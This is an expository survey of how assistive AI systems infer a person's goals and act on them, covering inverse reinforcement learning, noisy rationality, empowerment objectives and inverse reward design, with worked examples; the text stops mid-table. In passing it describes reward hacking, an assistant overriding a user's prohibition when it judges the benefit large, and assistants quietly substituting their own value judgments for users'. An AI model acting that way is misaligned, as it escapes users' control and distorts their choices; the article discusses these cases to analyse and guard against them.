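# Inferring a person's objectives and acting on them in assistive AI

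## What an assistive system infers and what it does

Assistive AI is the design of systems that act for a person, such as a program that books travel, a software agent that edits files, or a robot that hands over a tool. Each system has to work out what the person wants, usually from little evidence, and then decide what to do. These two jobs can fail separately, though they can look like one because a good human helper does both at once.

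Suppose a traveller asks a travel assistant to get her to Chicago on Thursday but doesn't specify a time, price or airline. The assistant has a record of her last trip, when she took a seven o'clock flight although a cheaper one left at noon. It uses the request and the record as evidence to form a belief about her goal, perhaps that she cares more about arriving early than about the fare. It then chooses whether to book the early flight, book the cheap one, show her both, ask her, or do nothing yet. Finally, it acts, charging her card if it books a flight. An assistant can interpret the evidence well and still choose badly, for instance by buying a non-refundable ticket on a guess it could have checked with one question.

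### Terms

The system is the *assistant*, and the person it acts for is the *principal*. Terms for these roles vary in the literature. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses "human or principal" and "robot or agent", while *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) uses "agent" for the person who receives the help.

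Most formal work describes the world as a *Markov decision process*. At each moment the world is in some state s, someone takes an action a, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on s and a. A *reward function* r(s, a) gives a number to each action in each state, and it is the usual formal stand-in for what the principal wants. A *policy* π(a | s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward,

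V = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features. For the traveller, the features might be the fare and the hour of arrival, and the system learns what she wants by estimating how much weight she gives each. If she also avoids a certain airport but the airport is not a feature, no estimate of the weights will capture that preference.

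### Reading a reward off behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward function that observed behaviour serves, which is the reverse of planning, where the reward function is given and the behaviour is worked out from it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified a persistent problem they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour equally well. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every policy is then optimal.

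Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work together with a parallel literature in economics, and they state the problem exactly. Take the true reward r and any function h that assigns a number to each state. The altered reward

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state, leads to the same policy as r. Whatever h adds on the way into a state, it takes back on the way out, so the total never depends on the route. No amount of watching in that one environment can separate the two rewards. But if the transition probabilities change, the two can recommend different behaviour. That matters a good deal for assistance, because people want help in situations where nobody has watched them yet. Extra assumptions about the reward can narrow the set. So can variety: Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues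 (2021) that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments fixes the reward up to a constant.

Even so, the method has worked at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a robot that learns from someone's mornings that the person wants coffee should not come to want coffee itself. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained that a robot that naively optimises the reward behind a person's morning routine would wash its own face and then try to drink coffee, whereas a helpful robot would make the coffee while the person is washing. The solution is to make the assistant's objective always the principal's reward, so that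 only its estimate of that reward changes.

### Noisy rationality

Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour they observed was optimal. Real people misclick, hurry and change their minds. The usual way to allow for this is *noisy rationality*, the assumption that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come to pick the best option nearly every time. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, explain that the modelled person acts almost at random when the options differ little, and almost always chooses the best option when it is much better than the rest.

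With this formula the assistant can turn the traveller's last booking into a number. Suppose she has one of two goals, to arrive early or to save money. Before looking at her record, the assistant gives "arrive early" a probability of 0.30, because most customers go for the fare. Under each goal the flight that suits it is worth 2 and the other flight 0, and β is 1. Someone who wants to arrive early then takes the early flight with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. Someone who wants to save money takes it with probability 0.12. She took the early flight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of what she did under that goal, and rescales so that the results add up to one:

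P(arrive early | early flight) = (0.30 × 0.88) / (0.30 × 0.88 + 0.70 × 0.12) = 0.76.

This new probability is the *posterior*. A single booking has raised the assistant's probability from 30% to 76%. The size of the increase depends on β, which nobody observes. The same booking would raise the probability to 54% if β were 0.5 and to 96% if β were 2, so an assistant that overestimates how carefully people choose will become nearly certain after a stray click.

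The formula's result also depends on how the options are listed. If the website had shown the early flight three times, under three airlines' codes, the formula would have counted three early options. A money-saver's chance of picking an early one would have risen from 12% to 29%, and the posterior would have been 59%, even though nothing about the traveller had changed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) deals with such artifacts by treating actions with equivalent effects as a single action.

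The meaning of the noise is less settled than the formula. Economists have long used the same formula, and Rawat and Rust explain that economists take the person to be choosing correctly, given things the analyst cannot see. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, treats the noise as error. The difference matters for what an assistant should do. It might correct an odd choice that was a mistake, but if the traveller took the more expensive flight because she knows something about Thursday that the assistant does not, it should leave her choice alone.

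### What can count as evidence

A booking is a choice from a visible list. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed how to model many other kinds of behaviour as choices from a list. For each kind, the modeller specifies what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each alternative stands for. The noisy-rationality formula then applies as before.

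When a person compares two robot motions, they choose between those two motions. When they demonstrate a task, they choose among all the paths they might have taken. A person who pushes a robot's arm chooses among all possible pushes, each of which stands for the altered path that would follow. Someone who switches the robot off chooses stopping there over whatever the robot was about to do. The instruction to avoid the rug stands for every path that keeps off the rug. Even a designer who writes down a reward function chooses among the functions they might have written, which is the idea behind inverse reward design.

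A person's choice of how to give feedback is also informative. In simulations without human subjects, Jeon and colleagues modelled someone who could either correct a robot near a patch of lava or switch it off. A learner that took account of the unused option ruled out more reward functions, and had smaller losses in new environments, than a learner that interpreted each signal by itself. The advantage disappeared when the simulated person picked between the two options at random. Jeon and colleagues also note that the modeller has to guess which options the person is choosing from, and a wrong guess may spoil the inference.

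Shah and colleagues inferred a person's preferences from the state of a room. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the fragile vase on the way. She has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase. Most of the ways she could have moved around without regard for it would have broken it, so she probably cares about it. The algorithm evaluates the histories that could have produced the present state to find which reward function makes that state likely.

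Shah and colleagues tried this in a few small simulated worlds. The robot avoided the vase, and in another world it began to harvest apples after seeing only that two apples were already in a basket. In a third, Alice had used up a battery to keep a toy train running. The algorithm inferred that she wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries. The dislike was not part of the true reward, but the robot still did the right thing, which is a small example of degeneracy. In the last world, the vase stood away from any route Alice would sensibly have taken, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it. A much cruder rule that penalised any change to the room saved that vase. The experiments also assumed that the robot knew in advance exactly how its world worked and which features mattered, which Shah and colleagues call unrealistic.

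### From belief to action

Fern and colleagues built the separation of belief and action into their assistant. One component keeps the posterior over the user's goals and revises it after each thing the user does. The other component uses the posterior to choose an action. Its basic rule scores an action a in state s by averaging over the goals g:

H(s, a) = Σ P(g) × Q_g(s, a).

Here Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then helping as well as possible, if the goal is g. Doing nothing is one of the actions, and it often scores highest when the posterior is spread over many goals.

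Researchers tested the design on the task of finding the right folder on a computer. The assistant suggested three folders, and when the user ignored them and clicked elsewhere, it used that click as evidence to make new suggestions. On 810 recorded requests to open or save a file, a simulated user needed an average of 1.23 clicks with this assistant. The average was 1.37 with an earlier system that predicted only once and considered fewer folders, and about 2.6 with the Windows default.

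A kitchen game played by 12 graduate students gives better evidence that the action rule matters apart from the user model. Fern and colleagues tested two versions of the rule with the same default user model. One stepped in sooner and saved the students 64% of their actions on average. The other tended to wait until one recipe stood out, and saved 54%.

Acting sooner is not always better. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two rules for choosing actions from the same posterior over goals, in a puzzle game of doors, keys and gems. An averaging rule, like the one above, takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals. A sampling rule draws one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and pursues it. When the quickest route to the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach,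 the averaging rule kept both likely goals open and the sampling rule was less safe. In the one problem where the posterior was wrong, the averaging rule failed, and the sampling rule sometimes helped by happening to draw the right goal.

### How the field got here

Economists were estimating preferences from sequences of choices by the late 1980s, and Ng and Russell brought a similar problem into machine learning in 2000. Fern and colleagues first presented their model of assistance in 2007. They treated the user as part of the environment, with a goal hidden from the assistant and habits the assistant learns. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who knows the reward function and may act to teach it to the assistant. Models of this kind are now called assistance games. Researchers still work on them, but by about 2022 developers of commercial language models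 commonly used a different method. They trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then tuned the language model against it. This method has no second player and no explicit estimate of what a particular user wants. Language-model agents now use tools to send messages, buy things, run code and change files.

When an assistant can spend money, a sensible plan and a correct belief about what its principal wants may not be enough, because it may also need permission. In the kitchen game, Fern and colleagues did not let the assistant pour ingredients, however confident it was about the recipe, because pouring is irreversible. The traveller may want the early flight, and booking it may be the right choice, but the actions she has permitted, the assistant's *authorization scope*, do not include charging her credit card. Any assistive system therefore raises three questions: what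 does the principal want, what should the assistant do about it, and who decides each of these?

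## Why knowing the goal does not settle the action

There are three reasons to treat inferring what someone wants and deciding how to help them as separate problems. First, the same belief about a person's goal can support different actions when the stakes differ. Second, a person's behaviour does not determine the goal, however much of it the assistant observes. Third, an assistant can sometimes help without estimating the goal at all, though this claim, which has inspired a good deal of research, is easy to overstate.

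### One belief, different stakes

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy the photos on her phone, and the assistant is 90% sure that she wants a certain batch gone. It can move the batch to a folder from which she can get it back, or it can erase it. If she does want the photos gone, either action is worth 1 to her. If she doesn't, moving them costs her 2, because she has to notice and bring them back, and erasing them costs her 20. Leaving the phone alone is worth 0. The expected values are

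moving: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7

erasing: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1.

The belief is the same in both lines. Moving the photos is worth doing, and erasing them is worse than doing nothing.

More generally, if success is worth 1 and a mistake is worth −c, acting beats doing nothing only when the probability of being right is above c / (1 + c). That threshold is 67% for moving the photos and just over 95% for erasing them, so the assistant can't use the same one for both. At 96%, erasing beats doing nothing, but moving is still better because it gains as much and risks less. Erasing could be the better choice only if it gave the user something extra, such as free storage. If that raised the value of a correct erasure to 1.5, the assistant would have to be more than 97% sure before erasing beat moving.

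The assistant cannot calculate the 2 and the 20 from its 90%. They depend on whether the phone has a backup, how long the folder keeps its contents and how much the user would miss the pictures. The assistant could also ask the user, but asking has its own drawbacks.

An assistant that is certain of a person's goal may still not know which action to take. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot that knows exactly where the person is going could get them there by clearing a path or by carrying them. Someone learning to walk again after an operation might badly want to walk, while someone late for a train might prefer to be carried.

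### Many goals behind the same behaviour

The assistant's 90% usually comes from what the user has done before. Watching a person in varied environments removes much of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, but this assumes the observer knows how the person turns wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption.

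They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the policy π and looks for a pair such that p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

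The traveller who keeps booking early flights may want to arrive early and be choosing well. She may also want to arrive late and reliably pick the worst flight for it, or have no preference and book the early flight out of habit. All three explanations predict the same bookings, so another year of bookings would not distinguish between them. But the assistant should book the early flight if she wants to arrive early and the late one if she wants to arrive late, while if she has no preference the choice hardly matters.

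Most people would dismiss the perverse traveller as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the natural way to formalise this reaction, preferring the simplest pair, does not pick out the right one. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate the policy, so the policy's complexity is roughly a lower limit on the pair's. Some absurd pairs come very close to that limit. In one, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This pair implies that the person never makes a mistake, because even their slips are what they wanted.

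Another construction reverses the signs. If a planner p and a reward R produce the policy, then so do the reward −R and a planner that pursues the opposite of any reward it receives. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so preferring the simplest explanation cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

A realistic pair would have to record where the person is biased and by how much, which probably makes it longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and support it with examples. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the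 realistic pair is the shortest. The paper excludes such languages as unreasonable, but it doesn't draw a sharp line between them and reasonable ones.

People can still infer goals. They do it all day, and they often agree about what a third person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. The travel assistant turned one booking into a probability of 76% by assuming that the planner is noisily rational, so the figure is only as good as that assumption. Without any assumption about the planner, the assistant cannot even limit the damage very well. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as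 large as the worst possible one.

### What a person cannot show

An assistant can get the planner wrong by misjudging what the person is able to do. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) studies people who teach a robot arm by steering it with a joystick. In its main example, a user wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but she is not skilled with the joystick and spills three quarters of the coffee even at her best. The robot has to work out whether she meant to spill it.

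The answer depends on the person's *choice set*, all the movements she could have shown. Jonnavittula and Losey apply the noisy-rationality formula to the movements in this set, which the robot has to estimate.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the guess matters. Suppose the robot considers two possible rewards, the share of the coffee that stays in the cup and the share that spills. It gives them equal probability at the start, and β is 5. The user spills 75% of the coffee.

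| What the robot assumes she could have spilled | Probability that she wants the cup upright | Probability that she wants to spill |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 8% | 92% |
| 75% or 100% | 78% | 22% |
| 75% only | 50% | 50% |

If a robot assumes that a person who spills coffee had full control of the arm, it concludes that she likes spilling coffee, because she could have chosen three other movements that would have spilled less. If it assumes that her only alternative was to empty the cup, the same spill is evidence that she was being careful. If it assumes that she had no alternative, it learns nothing about her preferences from the spill.

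Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this pattern holds generally in the simplified case of a person who always makes the best choice available. A robot that overestimates a person's abilities becomes too confident, and in the worst case it ends up certain of the wrong reward. A robot that underestimates them becomes too cautious, and in the worst case it never updates its belief. Standard methods overestimate people's abilities because they assume that a person could have produced any movement the robot can physically make.

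Waiting for the person to reveal their limits takes too long, because people don't deliberately demonstrate their failures when they are teaching. If a user could either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead have the robot build a small choice set from the demonstrations. It adds versions with random disturbances, with fewer joystick commands, or with commands that change less often. The person could presumably have done any of these, so the robot looks for a reward that makes the actual demonstration better than these alternatives.

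Jonnavittula and Losey tested their method with four kinds of simulated task and then with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to teach a seven-jointed arm. They built a handicap into each task. In the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The method estimated the intended reward more accurately than a standard method that assumed unlimited ability. The arm's behaviour also came closer to what the students had wanted, and they rated the method higher. This is thin evidence about the method's intended users, who include elderly people and people with physical disabilities. The rules for generating alternatives may also need retuning for each setting.

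The study also shows why choosing a model partly determines how the robot acts. A robot that has learned nothing can still hold the cup level as a precaution or ask for another demonstration, but one that is certain its user wants coffee spilled will pour it on the floor. Jonnavittula and Losey prefer to err on the side of underestimating people because the robot might otherwise become certain of the wrong goal and act on it.

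### Helping without estimating the goal

Du and colleagues proposed that an assistant could avoid these difficulties by increasing a person's control over their surroundings, whatever the person wants to do with it. They measured control with *empowerment*, a quantity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. The empowerment of a state s is

𝓔(s) = max I(A; S_T | s), with I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s).

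Here A is a sequence of actions by the person, S_T is the state T steps later, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing A. The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits, so the mutual information I is the amount by which knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about S_T. Engineers call its maximum the capacity of a channel, whose input here is the person's actions and whose output is the future state.

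Someone in a room with four unlocked doors to four different places has two bits of empowerment, since log₂ 4 = 2. If there were only one door and she had to take it, she would have none. A lift that stops at a random floor whatever button she presses also gives her no empowerment, even though she could end up on many floors. Extra doors that lead to the same place don't add any either.

Du and colleagues first compared this objective with goal inference in a small simulated grid. A simulated person tried to reach a goal square but could not move the blocks in the way. A robot could move them but could not see the goal. One version of the robot kept a posterior over possible goals and acted on it, and another acted to increase the person's empowerment. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

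| What the robot used | Person hemmed into a corner | Person hemmed in at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidate goals, one of them correct | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Two candidate goals, neither correct | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Every square as a candidate goal | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Empowerment, with no goal estimate | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

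With a short and correct list of goals, inference worked every time and took fewer steps. It broke down when the list was wrong or very long. In the failed trials, the robot had pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the robot no new evidence, so both stayed there until time ran out. A robot pursuing empowerment would have moved the block because the block was limiting where the person could go.

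The early test with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. A software copilot could alter the player's commands. Each of 20 participants played 50 rounds with each of two copilots. Both copilots earned reward for landing at the right site, though they could not see where it was, and one also earned a bonus for the player's control of the craft. True empowerment took too long to compute, so the bonus used a rough substitute, the spread of the craft's final positions over ten random continuations. Players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus, which had learned to slow and steady the craft. The experiment shows that rewarding control improves a copilot that is already rewarded for landing, but not that rewarding control is enough by itself.

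The rough substitute did not scale. In 2024 Myers, Ellis and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the maximum in the definition with the influence that people have when they act as they usually do. They call this *effective empowerment*:

effective empowerment = E[ I₀ + γ·I₁ + γ²·I₂ + … ],

where I_t is the mutual information between the person's action at time t and a state some random number of steps later. The change makes the quantity easier to estimate from recorded behaviour. It also ties the measure to the things a person actually tries to do, since an action they never take no longer adds anything.

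Myers and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why raising this quantity should help:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (average reward),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. If the left side goes up, it raises the floor under the right side. The theorem needs a noisily rational person, a long horizon and a world in which the person can eventually reach every state. The average also runs over reward functions spread evenly across all possible states. The theorem is therefore a statement about a whole population of possible users. An individual who cares about one particular outcome gets no guarantee from it.

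With only two blocks in the grid, the new method and the older one from Du and colleagues performed about equally well. With five or more, the older method did worse than a robot that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their assistant in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, again without real people, using a simulated partner that imitated human play. In a cramped kitchen their assistant scored 91, against 39 for an assistant that inferred a reward and 5 for the older empowerment method. But a random assistant scored 69, so both rival methods had failed badly, and the result is weak evidence of how well goal inference can do. The margins over reward inference were smaller in two other kitchens, 72 against 60 and 8.4 against 6.0.

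### Stopping where the choices begin

When a coding assistant suggests a long block of code, it often gets most of it right but makes one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write only the predictable part of the code and then stop.

Their method takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and looks at the text that followed. A language model estimates how probable that text was. The method keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold:

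i* = the largest i for which −log π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η.

A token is a short piece of text, π̂ is the language model's probability estimate, and η sets the threshold. Training then teaches the assistant to produce only that continuation. When the next few words are predictable, typing them gives a programmer little influence over how the program turns out. If the assistant types them, the programmer reaches the next decision sooner.

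A small model trained this way more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative in simulations on 554 programming problems, with another language model standing in for the programmer. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants: the trained model and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens.

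| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants preferred the assistant that did less, although they accepted fewer of its suggestions. The acceptance rates imply about 17 accepted suggestions per person, compared with about 21 for the other assistant. Participants also found its suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but with 18 people that difference could easily be chance. The study supports restraint in a coding assistant, but it does not show how this one would compare with an assistant that asked the programmer what the function was for. Ellis and colleagues used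 only competition problems, which differ a good deal from everyday software.

"Without a goal estimate" also needs qualifying, because a language model that predicts the next line of a program has learned a good deal about what the programmer is trying to do, even if no part of it lists possible goals. The standard for predictable text was also fairly loose. A continuation needed a total probability of about 80% in the simulations, but only about 6% in the study with people. Ellis and colleagues removed the explicit goal estimate and the attempt to finish the job based on it. The claim that assistance can work without these is narrower than the claim that it needs no inference, and it is better supported.

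### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment is limited as an objective because many of the things people care about most involve giving up alternatives. The user with the unwanted photos has more possible futures if she keeps them all than if she deletes some, so an assistant that aimed only to maximize her options would have a reason to leave her phone cluttered. Myers and colleagues give the weightier example of a couple who have a child. The couple will have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason.

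Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear connection with the ability to reach goals. They propose to measure a person's power directly from a wide range of goals that the person might have:

power = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ.

C_g is the probability that the person would attain goal g, discounted for delay, and the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more than gambles. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, and ignoring delay, a person who can attain either of two goals for certain has one bit of power, while a person who can attain each of four goals with probability one half has zero bits.

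This measure doesn't require the assistant to know the person's actual goal. But to calculate C_g, the assistant needs a model of what the person would do if g were their goal. That model is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the assistant cannot infer it from behaviour alone. Heitzig and Potham have so far worked the idea out in theory and for stylised situations, and they leave tests to a companion paper.

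A second objection concerns other people. A manager's scheduling assistant can keep the manager's week flexible by reserving meeting rooms early and often, and everyone else on the team then has trouble finding one. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define the *disempowerment* of a bystander as the empowerment the bystander would have had with a reference assistant, for example one that acts at random, minus what they have with the trained assistant:

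D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant),

where J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time. If D_B is positive, the assistant has reduced the bystander's influence.

Yang and colleagues generated many small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. Bystanders lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of these worlds, depending on the conditions. The assistants had no hostile aim and treated the bystander's loss as just another feature of the environment. How often this happened depended strongly on the assistant's objective, even in identical layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. The simulated people had fixed habits and never pushed back, whereas colleagues short of a meeting room surely would. A designer could add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, but somebody would have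 to choose how much weight to give it, and that choice can't be settled by measuring control.

An assistant can also disempower a person while leaving all their options open. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real-world use of language models, addresses assistants that substitute their own value judgments for the user's. A user might discuss an environmental question with an assistant and, without noticing, adopt its view of how to weigh the economy against nature. Her actions still affect the world as much as before, so a measure of mutual information might not show a loss. But she may now be using that influence for something she would not have chosen.

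### Is there only one problem?

A decision theorist could accept all of this and still deny that inference and action are two problems. Someone who has a probability for every possible goal and a value for every outcome needs nothing else to choose an action. They can average the value of each action over the goals, as in the photo example, and pick the best. On this view, how much the user minds losing a picture is part of what she wants, so an assistant that doesn't know this hasn't fully learned her goal. The same is true of a preference for walking down the hallway. Empowerment also fits this view, as a rule of thumb that works reasonably well when the probability is spread over many goals.

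As a claim about an ideal reasoner, this is right. It holds for a real assistant only if the model of the person, the costs and the list of permitted actions are already correct. The photo example is easy to spoil in each respect:

- Suppose a child playing with the phone made many of the deletions from which the assistant learned, and the true chance that the user wants the batch gone is 60%. Moving the photos is then worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and even the cautious action is a mistake.
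- Suppose the folder empties itself after 30 days and the user never looks there. A wrong move then costs 20, like a wrong erasure. The assistant still calculates 0.7, and the true figure is −1.1.
- Suppose the user shares the album with her sister and has told the assistant not to remove anything from it. The sum may come out positive, but it does not give the assistant permission.

The assistant should attach probabilities to these things too, where it can, but doing so does not remove the need for assumptions. To work out how probable the user's behaviour is under each goal, the assistant has to average over possible planners, which requires a prior probability for each one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that observation plus a preference for simplicity will not provide a suitable prior. Someone has to supply it, and if it is wrong, the assistant may still report high confidence.

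Permission comes from the user, so an assistant cannot discover it by estimating what she wants. If the assistant treats her prohibition as one more disadvantage to weigh, it will override the prohibition whenever it estimates a large enough benefit, even though the prohibition matters most when that estimate is wrong.

So it helps to build some protection into the action itself that does not rely on the inference. A folder that actually keeps the photos limits the loss from a mistake to 2, whether the 90% estimate came from a good or bad model of the user.

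## Inverse reward design: the stated objective as evidence

For many systems, a designer writes down the objective, so the system does not have to infer it from behaviour. The designer usually tests the objective in a few situations and stops adjusting it once the system does the right thing in all of them. Later the system meets a situation that nobody tested. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the system should treat the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind.

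In an example from "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer called Alice builds a robot, Rob, that drives to a target. She expects grass and dirt along the way, so she trains a perception system to recognise them and writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Then Rob comes to lava. The perception system wasn't trained on lava and classifies it more or less at random, so the reward function gives it an arbitrary score, and Rob drives in if that score happens to be good.

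Alice's reward function is a *proxy reward*, and it failed because she left something out. Designers call the result a *negative side effect*. A proxy can also fail through *reward hacking*, where a system earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. For example, a vacuum cleaner might eject dust to collect it again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted one method to deal with both problems.

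They argue that Alice's failure to mention lava in her reward function is no evidence that she doesn't mind it. Her tests contained no lava, so a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in them as the one she wrote. People interpret speech in a similar way, by considering what else the speaker might have said. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that others are not, since a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

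### From the proxy to a posterior

Singh and colleagues described the designer's side of the problem in 2010. The designer has a true reward in mind and expects the robot to work in a particular environment. She has some idea of how the robot would behave under each reward function she could write, and she tries to choose one that makes it do well by the true reward. *Inverse reward design* reverses this problem. The robot knows which reward function she chose, which environment she chose it for and which others she could have written, and it infers the true reward.

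Let ξ be a route through the environment and φ(ξ) its features added up, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. The reward for the route is w·φ(ξ), where w is a list of weights. Alice wrote the proxy weights w̃ for the training environment M̃, and her true weights are w\*. The paper models her choice as

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\*·φ(ξ)]).

The expectation is over the routes that the robot would take in M̃ if it pursued w̃. This is the noisy-rationality formula again, with reward functions as the options. The value of each option is how well the behaviour it produces in training serves Alice's true reward. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards.

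Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w), with Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ_v) dv.

Here φ̃ is the average features of the robot's behaviour in training under the proxy Alice wrote, and φ_v is the same average under another proxy v she could have written. Her proxy affects the posterior only through φ̃, so two proxies that look quite different but produce the same behaviour in training lead to the same posterior.

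A small example shows what the robot learns and what it doesn't. Suppose β is 1 and the training environment has a quick route across grass and a slow one over dirt. If Alice dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 2 points more to her. If she doesn't mind grass, the grass route is worth 2 points more. She could have written either of two proxies, one leading to each route, and she wrote the one that sends Rob over the dirt. Rob also considers three possible weights for lava.

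| Possibility | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Alice dislikes grass | 50% | 88% |
| Alice does not mind grass | 50% | 12% |
| Lava weight is −10 | 33% | 33% |
| Lava weight is 0 | 33% | 33% |
| Lava weight is +1 | 33% | 33% |

Rob has learned a good deal about grass but nothing about lava, because no training route crosses lava. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero, both in the numerator and in Z̃(w), so its three possible values keep their initial probabilities.

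The constant Z̃(w) is necessary. Without it, a reward function that added 100 points to every route would look enormously more probable than one that did not, although the extra points would give Alice no reason to prefer one proxy to another. Dividing by Z̃(w) cancels their effect. But to compute the constant exactly, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward function Alice could have written, to find out how it would behave under each. There are infinitely many such functions when the weights can take any value.

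Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies and adds up their terms:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ).

The first term, for the behaviour that w itself would produce, improved the results. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) suggests that this is because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no achievable behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour that w produces. The robot can plan for the sampled proxies once and reuse the results, but the first term requires it to solve a new planning problem for every candidate w.

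The other approximation adds up over routes instead of proxies:

Z(w) = ( ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ )^β.

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the proxy, treats that behaviour as if it had been demonstrated β times, and infers a reward from the demonstrations. A larger β means the robot assumes Alice is a more reliable designer.

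### Crossing the lava

Rob is now in a new place, where crossing one cell of lava would save 4 points compared with going round. Its posterior still assigns a probability of one third to each of the possible lava weights, −10, 0 and +1.

| Lava weight | Value of crossing, compared with going round |
|---|---|
| −10 | −6 |
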